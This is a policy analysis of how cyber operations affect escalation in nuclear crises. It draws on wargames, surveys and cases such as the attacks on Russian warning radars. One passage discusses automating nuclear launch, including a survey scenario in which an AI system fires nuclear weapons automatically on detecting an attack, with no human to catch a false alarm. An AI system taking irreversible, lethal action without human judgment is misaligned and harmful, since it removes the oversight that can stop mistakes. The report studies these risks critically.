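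Americans' most popular proportional cyber response, with 130 choices, was to improve their own cyber defences. This is sensible in a crisis, but it is not a cyber operation against the rival, so it provides little evidence about whether such an operation would help de-escalate.

One of the harsher options on the list was a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command system. Twenty-four Russians and eight Americans chose it, and it was the Russians' most popular escalatory cyber option. These counts are too small to support a comparison between the countries, but they do show that cyber options can include one of the most dangerous moves in a nuclear crisis. Schneider and colleagues studied this kind of attack in a separate wargame with 580 players.

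Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024), in *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures*, report more experimental wargames, again with evenly matched rivals and with random variation in both the cyber trigger for the crisis and the responses available. They found that players with cyber options escalated less because they used them instead of other measures, and that players without them took more conventional, escalatory actions whatever had triggered the crisis. These results fit the plans people made in the 400-person experiment better than they fit the preferences people stated there. The two studies share two authors and much of their design, and may share participants, so it is safer not to count the 2024 article as an independent replication.

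### How people react to a cyberattack

In all these experiments, participants chose a response to a rival. But a cyber option can calm a crisis only if the rival also holds back after the operation. The closest evidence on how the rival would react comes from surveys that ask people how they would want their government to respond to an attack.

Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans about an attack on US infrastructure and described the results on Good Authority. According to slides published by the research company NSI (2018), the survey had nine scenarios, in which a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on a power plant caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. The researchers could therefore change the means of attack while keeping the type of harm the same.

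When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory air strikes if it was a cyberattack, compared with 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. People therefore responded to the means of attack as well as the damage, which supports the part of the off-ramp theory about public anger. Still, support for air strikes after a cyberattack was high enough to be a concern.

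Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the difference. People may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, since none has happened. They may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker, or they may find a failed power grid less frightening than a bomb. If people hold back because they are unsure who attacked them, they may hold back less in a nuclear standoff, when their country already has an obvious enemy.

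Americans are more comfortable with retaliation in kind. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that they support answering cyberattacks with cyberattacks. But Inkstick Media quotes Leal and Musgrave as warning of "some pressure for harsher responses as the severity of an attack increases". A leader might therefore find a cyber response easy to defend after a minor attack but much harder to defend after an attack that killed many people. The surveys cover only the American public, so they cannot show how Kim Jong-un, who has much less reason to worry about voters, would react to an attack on his missiles.

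Officials in wargames have been more nervous about cyber operations than these results might suggest. Fischerkeller cites Schneider's study of games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The opponent, the seriousness of the crisis and the cyber capabilities varied from game to game. In five of the six games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after starting conventional attacks. They said they feared escalation, and some worried that cyberattacks could "lead to nuclear war".

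Players used the conventional weapons first, which is almost the opposite of treating cyber operations as an off-ramp. Their fear of escalation does not show that cyber operations are escalatory, and they may have overestimated how strongly an opponent would react. Kreps and Schneider note that, in crisis wargames, American decision-makers have been more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force. However, a government that shares the players' fear might read an incoming cyber operation as a sign that its opponent has stopped being careful.

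### Threats of cyber operations

A leader could also threaten a cyber operation, hoping never to carry it out. Such threats are hard to study because when no attack follows, researchers cannot tell whether the threat worked or the opponent had never planned to attack.

Tantalus, a wargame that Booth and Reddie (2026) describe in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, separates planning an action from carrying it out. Each player first selects an action. Other players can then make threats, and if a threat is relevant to the planned action, the player can change that action before the game carries it out. This lets the researchers see attacks that players planned but abandoned after a threat. They collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players.

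Cyber threats were less effective than nuclear threats at changing players' plans. Booth and Reddie conclude that players did not doubt the other side's ability to carry out cyber threats, but regarded them differently from nuclear threats. In a real crisis, an opponent might doubt that ability, because a government that proves it has an exploit helps its opponent fix the flaw. Real cyber threats could therefore be even less effective than those in the game.

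Players planning cyberattacks were about as likely to back down when threatened as players planning conventional attacks. This suggests that a leader in a standoff might use a threat, not necessarily a cyber one, to keep an opponent from adding cyberattacks to the crisis. Yet players made such threats much less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, as if they thought it inevitable.

These comparisons call for caution because players chose when to make threats, and they may have saved nuclear threats for situations that differed in other ways. The game also lets players reconsider only after a relevant threat, and some might have changed their minds without one if given the chance. That would make threats in general look more effective than they are, although it would matter less when comparing kinds of threat. Booth and Reddie acknowledge that players may behave differently from real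 policymakers.

### Uncertainty about the attacker

A government that does not know who attacked it cannot easily decide whom to threaten or punish. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025) describe three games they ran at CSIS. Senior experts played members of the US cabinet after a simulated deadly cyberattack on the United States.

| Suspected attacker | Attack | Certainty about the attacker | Deaths | Players who said the US was at war |
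|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electricity grid in winter | Very low | A few | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago water plant | Low | Tens | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | High | Thousands | 8 of 9 |

Uncertainty about who was behind the attack slowed players most in the Russian game. One private security company blamed the Russian government, another blamed activist hackers, and the NSA had not reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to accuse Russia anyway. Others wanted to wait, partly because they doubted that allies would support the use of force without proof, but they worried that delay would not deter another attack. One player said they had to "hurry up and wait". Against Iran, where the intelligence agencies were confident, players moved quickly to military strikes.

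Attribution alone cannot explain the difference in speed. The Iranian attack also killed far more people, and Iran was a weaker opponent that lacked the large nuclear arsenals that made players worry about a world war with Russia or China. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and propose another 30 to 40 games to separate these factors.

The Chinese game suggests that a crisis can make uncertainty about an attacker's identity matter less. Intelligence agencies had only low confidence that China had poisoned the water, but China was already blockading Taiwan and disrupting American military communications, which seemed to reduce the players' doubts. China was responsible in the scenario, but the same reasoning would have led the players to blame it if someone else had poisoned the water. In a nuclear standoff, a government may likewise treat its opponent as the obvious suspect long before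 investigators have finished.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) better isolates the effect of attribution, in an experiment with 2,025 Americans. The researchers varied how certain the government was about the attacker and asked people which response they preferred. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives the example of intelligence agencies being 70 percent sure that China was behind one attack and 40 percent sure that Britain was behind another. In the experiment, support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the effect depended on the suspect, and allies got more benefit of the doubt. The results suggest that people would be less patient with a nuclear rival than with an ally, but the experiment didn't measure how fast a government would act.

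The CSIS games also cast doubt on the assumption, built into some of the experiments, that a cyber option would be ready to use. Valeriano and Jensen's participants, for example, could pick a cyber response from a list without asking whether anyone had the access to carry it out. In CSIS's Russian game, players in cyber roles told their colleagues that they had nothing ready to use against Russian infrastructure and would probably need weeks. All three groups wanted some cyber retaliation, but they doubted that it would be enough to satisfy the public or prevent another attack.

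## A wargame with a cyber weapon against nuclear command

Most of the cyber options in Valeriano and Jensen's experiments were mild, such as stealing soldiers' personal data. The International Crisis Wargame gave some players a far stronger one, an exploit that could stop a rival from launching its nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the game from 2018 to 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams to find out what a team would do with such an exploit, and how it would react if it learned that its rival had one.

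Theorists had made conflicting predictions. Many saw fear as the danger. A state that doubts it could retaliate after an attack may fire first, or give commanders advance authority to launch so that nobody can block its retaliation by cutting off the capital. Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, warned in 1987 that the superpowers' command systems might come to "take seriously the need to strike first". Other theorists expected uncertainty to make leaders cautious. Still others worried about confidence, because a state that is sure of its exploit may attack when it would otherwise have held back. In the wargame, teams that have only a vulnerability would be expected to use nuclear weapons most often if fear is the danger, and teams with an exploit if confidence is.

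### How the game worked

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country called Our State, with roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. Its neighbour and rival, Other State, was its equal. Both could launch nuclear weapons from land, sea and air.

In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, sends in security forces and declares that it now rules the region. It threatens to defend its gains by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the second scenario, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

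Teams did not play against a live opponent. For each scenario, a team wrote a plan and chose actions from a list of sixteen, and each player then answered a survey about the reasons for the team's decisions. A team's choices in the first scenario did not affect the second, so every team faced the same events and the plans were easy to compare.

Before planning, each team received two cards, one about access to Other State's nuclear command system and one about weaknesses in its own. The researchers assigned the cards at random, so teams had an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither.

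| | Exploit card | Vulnerability card |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | "a new cyber exploit/access to attack Other State's NC3" | Intelligence reports that Other State has an exploit against Our State's NC3 |
| Chance of success | "high probability of success" | High, in Other State's own assessment |
| Effect | "cuts off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks" | Cuts off Our State's ability to launch |
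| Duration of the effect | "undetermined amount of time" | The same |
| Secrecy | "relatively covert", though attribution may be possible in the long run | The same |
| Main unknown | "unclear how long this exploit/access against NC3 will exist" | "unclear how to mitigate the NC3 vulnerability" |

The researchers deliberately made the exploit very powerful. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely changed how people behaved in a crisis. If even this exploit had not changed their behavior, the researchers could have concluded that weaker ones would not either.

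About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts and 15 percent cyber experts. They played at the US Naval War College, the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, and universities including MIT and Stanford, as well as in Norway, in Argentina and online. The researchers also ran the first scenario in Bangkok, at the end of an unofficial meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts. According to the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Wargame Series*, more than 600 people have now played the game, and teachers still use it, though the researchers no longer collect data.

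### What the teams did

In the first scenario no team used nuclear weapons. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and a third put their nuclear forces on alert. Of the 97 teams that played the second scenario, 85 percent launched air attacks, 81 percent ordered a nuclear alert and nine used nuclear weapons.

| Cards the team received | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
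|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half as often | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | None supplied | None supplied | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | None supplied | None supplied | 28% | 0% |

Nine teams is a small sample, but all nine had an exploit, compared with about half of all teams in the second scenario. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine would have one is about 1 in 500, roughly the same as tossing nine heads in a row. The gap between 21 and 11 percent, by contrast, amounts to about two teams and could easily be due to chance. The game therefore gives good evidence that having an exploit made nuclear use more likely in this scenario, but not that also having a vulnerability made it less likely.

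The evidence on nuclear alerts is weaker. In the first scenario, teams with exploits ordered alerts about 11 percentage points more often than teams without, but with about 30 teams in each group, this difference could be due to chance. In the second, almost 90 percent of teams with exploits ordered an alert, and teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

Having a vulnerability seems to have made teams less willing to use their exploit, but only while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit, and 23 percent of players on teams with both said in the survey that the vulnerability had restrained their use of cyber operations. This restraint had disappeared by the second scenario. One team wrote that it had to assume Other State had compromised its command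 system, so it would attack Other State's system to "buy time in preventing nuclear attack". If two states can each disable the other's nuclear forces, they may hold back from doing so in a minor dispute but not in a serious one.

The exploit also did not replace air strikes for most teams that had it. Only about 15 of the 97 teams in the second scenario launched no air attack. Even if all of those teams had an exploit, around 70 percent of the teams with exploits would still have launched air attacks. This is not surprising, because the teams were defending their country against an invasion.

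Just over 30 percent of the teams that had received no exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario. One team with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability planned to "deter nuclear attack by cyber attack on nuclear C3", even though, according to its card, it had no access to Other State's system.

### From the exploit to wider attacks

It may seem odd that a weapon for blocking nuclear launches went together with more nuclear use. The plans and surveys suggest how this could happen. Few teams set out the whole argument, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

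1. The exploit looks safer than an air strike because it is hidden and the attacker can deny it.
2. If it works, Other State cannot launch its nuclear weapons for a while.
3. Nobody knows how long the effect will last, so this is the moment to destroy those weapons by other means.
4. Some of the weapons may survive, so Our State should put its own nuclear forces on alert.

Many players said they used the exploit because it was a "less escalatory option". Some teams grouped it with special forces raids, apparently because both are less visible than air strikes or an invasion. In the surveys, however, the most common reason in both scenarios was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack, which is a counterforce aim. Many players therefore seem to have believed that disabling another country's nuclear weapons could be a restrained act if done by cyber attack.

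One exploit-only team planned to hack Other State's nuclear command, bomb its nuclear weapons with conventional forces, win back the lost territory and force a surrender. Another gave Other State three hours to withdraw after the cyberattack and threatened a nuclear attack if it did not. A third put its nuclear forces on alert "to reduce vulnerability to preemption" but did not plan to launch first. Schneider and colleagues see these plans as examples of the commitment problem that Gartzke and Lindsay described, because a state whose exploit may soon stop working is tempted to add military force while the exploit still works.

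Other State's leaders would have lost contact with their nuclear forces just as aircraft attacked those forces and Our State put its own nuclear forces on alert. Even if Our State meant the option to be restrained, Other State's leaders would have had good reason to think a nuclear first strike was under way. The game provides no evidence of how they would have reacted, because nobody played them.

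The researchers also read the written plans for the second scenario and found 43 that described counterforce.

| Means of counterforce in the plan | Number of plans |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack on nuclear command only | 20 |
| Cyberattack together with other attacks, such as air strikes | 19 |
| Other attacks only | 4 |

Of the 43 plans, 39 relied on a cyberattack on nuclear command. None of the four teams that planned only other attacks had received an exploit. Schneider and colleagues conclude that one of the main dangers of an exploit is that it encourages attacks by other means. The 19 plans that combined a cyberattack with other attacks support this conclusion, as does their finding that exploit-only teams were more likely to choose air or naval strikes on nuclear forces. But in the other 20 plans the cyberattack was the only counterforce measure. Some of those teams might otherwise have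 bombed missile sites, so the cyberattack may sometimes have been a substitute for strikes on nuclear weapons.

The count of 43 also includes both teams that received an exploit and teams that imagined one, so it doesn't compare randomly assigned groups. It does show that players who thought about disarming Other State nearly always thought of hacking it. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Schneider warned in an article on the Hoover Institution website that real governments might be tempted by such exploits if they wanted to neutralise a nuclear threat during a conventional war.

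This is consistent with the finding that milder cyber options can calm a crisis, because disrupting an ordinary network leaves the rival able to defend itself. Disabling its nuclear command system takes away its last protection and makes further attacks look safer.

### Did players trust the exploit too much?

Schneider and colleagues think that players were overconfident. The two cards had nearly identical wording, yet players tended to treat their exploit as dependable and their vulnerability as manageable. Many teams planned to patch the vulnerability or show that their system could withstand an attack, although they had read that nobody knew how to fix it. The teams that invented an exploit had no evidence that it would work.

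Some innocent explanations are possible. The exploit card described a capability the players' own government had, while the vulnerability card contained an intelligence report on what Other State believed about its own exploit. The report could have been wrong about that belief, or the belief itself could have been wrong, so it was reasonable to give the vulnerability card less weight. The exploit card also raised the possibility of losing the access, which was a reason to use it early. Even the teams with no exploit received a card about access to Other State's nuclear command, which may have given some of them the idea of attacking it.

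Using the exploit was not necessarily a sign of overconfidence either. Players in the second scenario knew that Other State was considering a nuclear first strike, and someone who thinks such an attack is close might try an exploit with only a small chance of stopping it. Some teams built an air campaign around the exploit, which is better evidence of overconfidence because their plans could fail disastrously if Other State could still launch.

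The game could not measure overconfidence directly. No umpire decided whether a cyberattack had worked, so the exploit had no true success rate for players to overestimate. But players did treat similar information about the two sides' exploits differently, and some relied on a capability they had no reason to believe they possessed. Both habits are worrying in people who advise a government, whatever the success rate of a real exploit.

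In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider recalls being baffled that uncertainty about cyber operations confused players and slowed them down but did not lead them to escalate. Giving them cyber capabilities of their own made them more confident. She now thinks the most likely route to nuclear war is deliberate escalation by a state that is sure it knows where its opponent is vulnerable. The wargame partly fits this view, because the nine teams that used nuclear weapons chose to do so, but it could not produce inadvertent escalation or accidental use, which would have needed a rival that reacted or a system that failed.

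### Teams with a vulnerability

Fear of being disarmed did not drive teams to strike first. No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and no team cited fear of a vulnerability in its plan as a reason to use them. On teams with only a vulnerability, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

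Gartzke and Lindsay thought a state in this position might either compromise or fire first. These players mostly chose restraint, but not always for reassuring reasons. One held back because "we didn't think we'd be able to" use nuclear weapons, and another doubted that "our nuclear deterrence was real". A government that stops believing in its own deterrent may be less likely to start a nuclear war, but it is easier to intimidate, and a rival that notices may demand more.

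The players also learned only that an exploit existed, and their communications never failed in the middle of an invasion. Leaders who suspect a weakness have time to discuss it, while leaders who have just lost contact with their submarines may have only minutes. The result therefore shows what a government does when it learns about a vulnerability, but not what it would do under attack.

### Handing the launch decision to commanders or machines

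Some teams responded to the vulnerability by planning to ensure that their nuclear weapons could be launched even if hackers cut the cabinet off, either by predelegating authority to lower commanders or by automating the launch. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another, which had a vulnerability and no exploit, planned to attack Other State's nuclear command anyway and to announce that all its own nuclear sites, including submarines, could retaliate on their own. The sites would do so if Other State attacked with nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

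Schneider and colleagues write that many teams turned to such measures, but they quote individual plans and give no count, so it is hard to judge how common the idea was. Its appeal is that a rival gains much less by hacking the capital's communications if lower commanders or a machine can launch without orders from the capital. Telling the rival this may deter it from trying.

The term "dead hand" comes from a Soviet Cold War system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe in *Delegating Destruction*. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

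A cyberattack that cut the link would have met only one of Dead Hand's two conditions, since there would have been no nuclear explosion. In the wargame's first scenario, one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability was less careful. It told its lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a "successful attack on our NC3". In the same scenario, 45 percent of the teams with only an exploit launched a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command. If one of those teams had faced the team that gave this order, a cyberattack that the attacker considered mild could have set off nuclear retaliation. The team that gave the order planned to tell Other State about it, which would have reduced this risk if Other State had heard the warning in time and believed it.

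Governments may be tempted to automate nuclear launch because rivals take automated threats seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically when it detected the NATO attack. The second version raised people's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points and the share who strongly opposed British military action from 11 to 20 percent.

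Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of the British parliament. They describe the overall evidence as somewhat inconsistent, though each study gave some support to the idea that automated threats are more credible or more effective. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on. In a real crisis a rival would probably be less certain, and the threat might work less well. The threat also differed from the one in the wargame, because Putin was protecting a conquest while the vulnerable teams were trying to protect their ability to retaliate.

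An automated launch system may act on a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a computer error and did not pass the report up the chain of command. An automatic system would have no one to make that judgment unless its designers had included a human in the process. Hackers might also break into the automatic system itself. A team that automates its launches because it fears hacking may therefore be exchanging one vulnerability for another, with less chance for a human to notice a problem.

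### How far the results apply outside the game

The exploit in the game is better than anything a government is likely to have. Schneider and colleagues call it unlikely unless the rival has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes command posts as the hardest targets for hackers, who would need to tap fibre-optic cables on the rival's territory or get close enough to intercept encrypted signals. Schneider also told The Record, in the interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, that a cyberattack "that worked two hours ago might not work" when the order comes. A president could ask the operators when they last tested the exploit, but the players had only a card that gave a high probability of success and nobody to question about it.

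This makes the game a poor guide to how often a state will have such an option, but a better guide to what leaders might do if they believed they had one. That belief could be wrong, and the teams that invented their own exploit suggest that leaders could form it on little evidence. An adviser who presents a fragile exploit as a reliable one could therefore do great harm.

The lack of a live opponent is a more difficult problem. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) accepts that a scripted rival makes the results easier to analyse, but objects that the consequences of players' actions are "muted or lost". A team could attack Other State's nuclear forces without facing retaliation, which may have made players bolder than a real cabinet. In the Tantalus game, where players face live opponents, Booth and Reddie found that threats led some players to abandon planned cyberattacks.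 A warning from Other State might have had the same effect in this game.

Schneider and colleagues reply that players did think ahead. Many plans included conditions such as "if Other State does this, we will do that", and some teams saved their exploit for later. This makes it more likely that the plans reflect serious thought about the next move. But planning a move is no substitute for playing it against a live opponent, who might also have made things worse by treating an attack on its nuclear command as the start of a nuclear war. The game is therefore evidence about how one side's plans might widen a war, but not about how the war would end.

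None of the players was deciding for a real country, though one was a former head of state. Expertise seems to have made little difference. Schneider told The Record that cyber and nuclear experts differed mainly in details, such as whether they remembered to call up the National Guard to help defend networks at home. In the second scenario, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 teams without one. These numbers are too small to show that teams with experts are more likely to use nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that they are less likely to.

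Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that elites and the public generally respond in the same way when researchers change a scenario. They also cite studies that found large differences in how willing the two groups are to support nuclear use. By this reasoning, the difference between teams with and without exploits is more likely to hold for real leaders than the share of teams that used nuclear weapons. The 21 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a president with an exploit would start a nuclear war.

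The way teams made decisions may even have kept that figure down. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal", whereas an American president can order a nuclear strike without the cabinet's agreement. On the other hand, a real leader would know that millions of people might die, and many teams avoided nuclear weapons even though nobody could die in the game.

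The game also used two equal states, each with several ways to launch nuclear weapons. North Korea is much weaker than the United States and has more reason to fear losing its few weapons in a first strike, so the finding that vulnerable teams held back may not apply to it. When asked how they would have acted against a stronger or weaker opponent, at least 40 percent of players said in each case that they would have used more cyber operations. These are only players' predictions about their own behavior, but they suggest that inequality between the states would not have made the exploit less attractive.

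These objections do least to weaken the finding that teams preferred to attack nuclear command in a severe crisis. The preference was very common among teams with an exploit, appeared even in teams without one, and was shared by experts. The finding that teams tended to plan further attacks around the exploit is also fairly well supported, though a live opponent might have deterred some of those attacks. The restraint of vulnerable teams probably holds for equal states that learn of a weakness before anyone uses it. Predelegation and automation are real temptations, but the game gives no reliable estimate of how often leaders would choose them.

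Schneider and colleagues recommend adding backups and message routes to nuclear command systems so that an attacker cannot be confident of disabling them. That uncertainty is meant to restrain the attacker, as uncertainty restrained the vulnerable teams in the game. They are less hopeful about an agreement not to hack each other's nuclear command, because a government that complied would have no real way to check whether its rivals did too.

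## How an attack on shared military networks can threaten nuclear forces

The teams in the wargame attacked the rival's nuclear command system on purpose. A government could also do so unintentionally, because nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, networks or command posts. Strategists call this entanglement. When forces are entangled, an operation against conventional air defences can also damage the system that warns of nuclear attack.

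### An invented case

Suppose State A and State B, both nuclear-armed, are in a standoff over an island. B's coastal radars could guide missiles against A's supply aircraft. A's air force proposes bombing the radars, but this would kill their crews on B's soil, so A's president chooses a cyber operation instead.

1. A's hackers already have access to the network that connects the coastal radars. At two in the morning they disable it, expecting the effect to last six hours and nobody to die.
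2. The radars send their data to a processing centre inland. A's planners know that the centre serves B's air defences. They do not know that it also handles data from the large radars that would warn B of a nuclear missile attack.
3. The centre stops working. B loses its view of the coast and part of its nuclear warning in the same minute.
4. B's duty officers report the loss but cannot explain it. The cause might be a fault, an attack by A or an attack by somebody else.
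5. B's leaders know that an enemy planning to destroy their nuclear forces would probably begin by blinding them. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about fifteen minutes.
6. B sends its mobile missiles out of their garages so that A cannot destroy them there. A's satellites detect the movement. A's leaders, who think they have done something mild, now wonder whether B is preparing to launch.

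No one in this scenario has made an obviously foolish decision yet. Whether B goes further depends on what it can find out in the next few minutes.

| What B checks | Reason to wait | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Other sensors | Warning satellites still work and show no launches | The satellites have failed too, or send their data through the same centre |
| Its own forces | Submarines at sea can retaliate whatever happens | It has a few missiles, in places A probably knows |
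| A's forces | Bombers and submarines are where they usually are | Bombers have left their bases and submarines have come close |
| The failure | The centre has broken down like this before | Engineers find an intruder in the launch communications as well |
| Its war plan | B plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate | B plans to launch before enemy missiles land |

The second row probably matters most, because a state that can retaliate after being hit loses much less by waiting. A phone call from A might also help, but A would have to admit to the operation, and an attacker about to launch would also have reason to make the same call.

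B could also respond without nuclear weapons, for instance by bombing the base where A's hackers work. In the Cold War false alarms, the people involved waited long enough to discover the mistake. War on the Rocks warns that leaders may be less cautious when deciding whether to answer a cyber operation with conventional force.

The United States has a partial counterpart to B's processing centre. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examines 2011 missile-warning rules that he obtained from US Strategic Command. Infrared satellites that detect missile launches sent their data to a ground station in Colorado, which supplied both regional commanders and the nuclear warning system. Regional commanders accepted more false alarms in exchange for speed because they have so little time to react to a short-range missile, while the rules left "little room for error"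 in nuclear warning. Operators of the regional system normally had to take two separate actions to release a report, but a site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis.

The American system also had safeguards. It used both infrared satellites and radar to confirm an attack on North America, and a second ground station could take over from the first. Strategic Command may have replaced these rules since 2011, but Hayes thinks the basic design remains, and with it the risk that one fault in the shared satellites or ground stations affects both kinds of warning at once.

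### Acton's argument about entanglement

James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, has done most to develop this argument. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for operations like A's, in which one side attacks a shared system to win a conventional fight and weakens the other's nuclear command as a side effect. He gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Non-nuclear weapons, including cyber weapons, have become better at reaching these systems. More of the systems now serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States cut back on spares after the Cold War to save money. And American, Russian and Chinese plans for conventional war all include attacks on the other side's command systems.

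Open sources describe many military systems with both nuclear and non-nuclear roles. According to *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018), American early-warning satellites and radars warn of nuclear attack and also trigger defences against conventional missiles. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them in a conventional war to protect its own satellites. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some Chinese bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades, so the brigades may share communications.

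Acton and colleagues expect China and Russia to react differently from the United States to an attack on shared military networks. China and Russia already worry that the United States could destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike, so an attack on their radars could make them disperse missiles, issue threats or, at the extreme, use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. The United States has little fear of being disarmed, but it could still misread an attack. If Russia disabled American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences, Washington might conclude that Russia was about to launch nuclear missiles at American cities. Even if Washington thought no nuclear attack was imminent, it might fear losing its ability to find and destroy Russia's mobile missiles later, and so decide to act while it still could.

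The war in Ukraine has provided a partial test of this risk. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian nuclear warning radars at Armavir and Orsk. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary on Ukraine's use of American weapons, Acton (2024) wrote that the attack had severely damaged the Armavir radar and raised the risk of nuclear use. A Ukrainian official said the attack had a conventional purpose, which was to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian forces in the south, according to *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations*. Acton doubted the benefit because the Orsk radar is too far away to help Russian operations in Ukraine. The United States officially told Ukraine that it was concerned, according to Liang (2024) in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*.

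Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is mildly reassuring. But it still had other radars, and it was fighting a country that has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russian leaders would have had more to fear if they had been fighting the United States.

Iran, which also had no nuclear weapons, did something similar on the first day of the 2026 war, when it damaged a large American-made warning radar in Qatar. Photographs described by The Aviationist (2026) show damage but not its full extent. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* notes that the United States treats the radar as part of its global missile defences, and that losing radars leaves fewer ways to check whether an alarm is false.

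Both were physical attacks, and a hole in a radar shows the side under attack roughly what happened and how far the damage goes. After a cyberattack on one network, B would have to ask which other systems the hackers had reached. A's choice of a cyberattack spared the radar crews, but this uncertainty could alarm B more than a bomb would have.

### Why spying can look like preparation for attack

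An intruder can cause alarm without disabling anything. B's engineers could look for clues to the intruder's purpose, such as whether the break-in began before the crisis or whether the hidden code had become more active. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that such clues are rarely decisive. Code in a power station's controls is more likely to be meant for an attack than for spying, but code in a military command network could be meant for either, because the network is worth both spying on and disabling.

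A could not easily reassure B either. To explain what its hackers were doing, A would have to reveal which networks they had entered, and B would then remove the hackers. Even if A honestly promised that they were only spying, it could change its mind the next day. There is some evidence that the hackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout started out as spies.

Acton adds that proof that an intrusion was only spying would not fully calm the target. Stolen data could show where a state's mobile missiles are, which an enemy would need to know to destroy them. Discovering the spying also proves to the state that some of its defences have failed, whereas a government photographed by a satellite usually never learns how much the pictures showed.

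Cyber alarms are also harder to disprove than missile alarms. If a radar falsely detects incoming missiles, the mistake becomes obvious when none arrive. A hidden cyberattack might produce no symptoms until a government tried to launch its weapons and could not, so the absence of symptoms proves little. A government that thinks its opponent is very skilled could therefore believe it had been attacked without any direct evidence. Acton also expects ordinary breakdowns to attract suspicion, partly because operators who might be blamed for a fault have a reason to suspect hackers.

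American officials have reacted to network intrusions with both alarm and restraint. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States found intruders in its military networks, and officials assumed that Iraq was responsible. The joint staff general in charge of information operations worried that an attack on one part of the system could delay a deployment. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Soon afterwards, officials discovered Russian hackers in unclassified American networks, and the deputy defence secretary told Congress in a secret briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The United States hacked back to learn more but did not use force.

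Neither discovery came during a crisis with the country that officials suspected of being ready to attack American nuclear forces. In such a crisis, Buchanan and Cunningham write, leaders may fear losing a capability if they wait, assume the worst about a hostile rival, or react in anger. An intrusion that cyber specialists consider routine may also shock senior officials. But leaders may instead judge that the intruder can do little harm, or that the dispute is not worth a war even if the threat is real. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* finds some support for restraint in American practice, but no sign that China had carefully studied the risk. In 2020, the United States and China had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents.

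### Schneider's analysis of network structure

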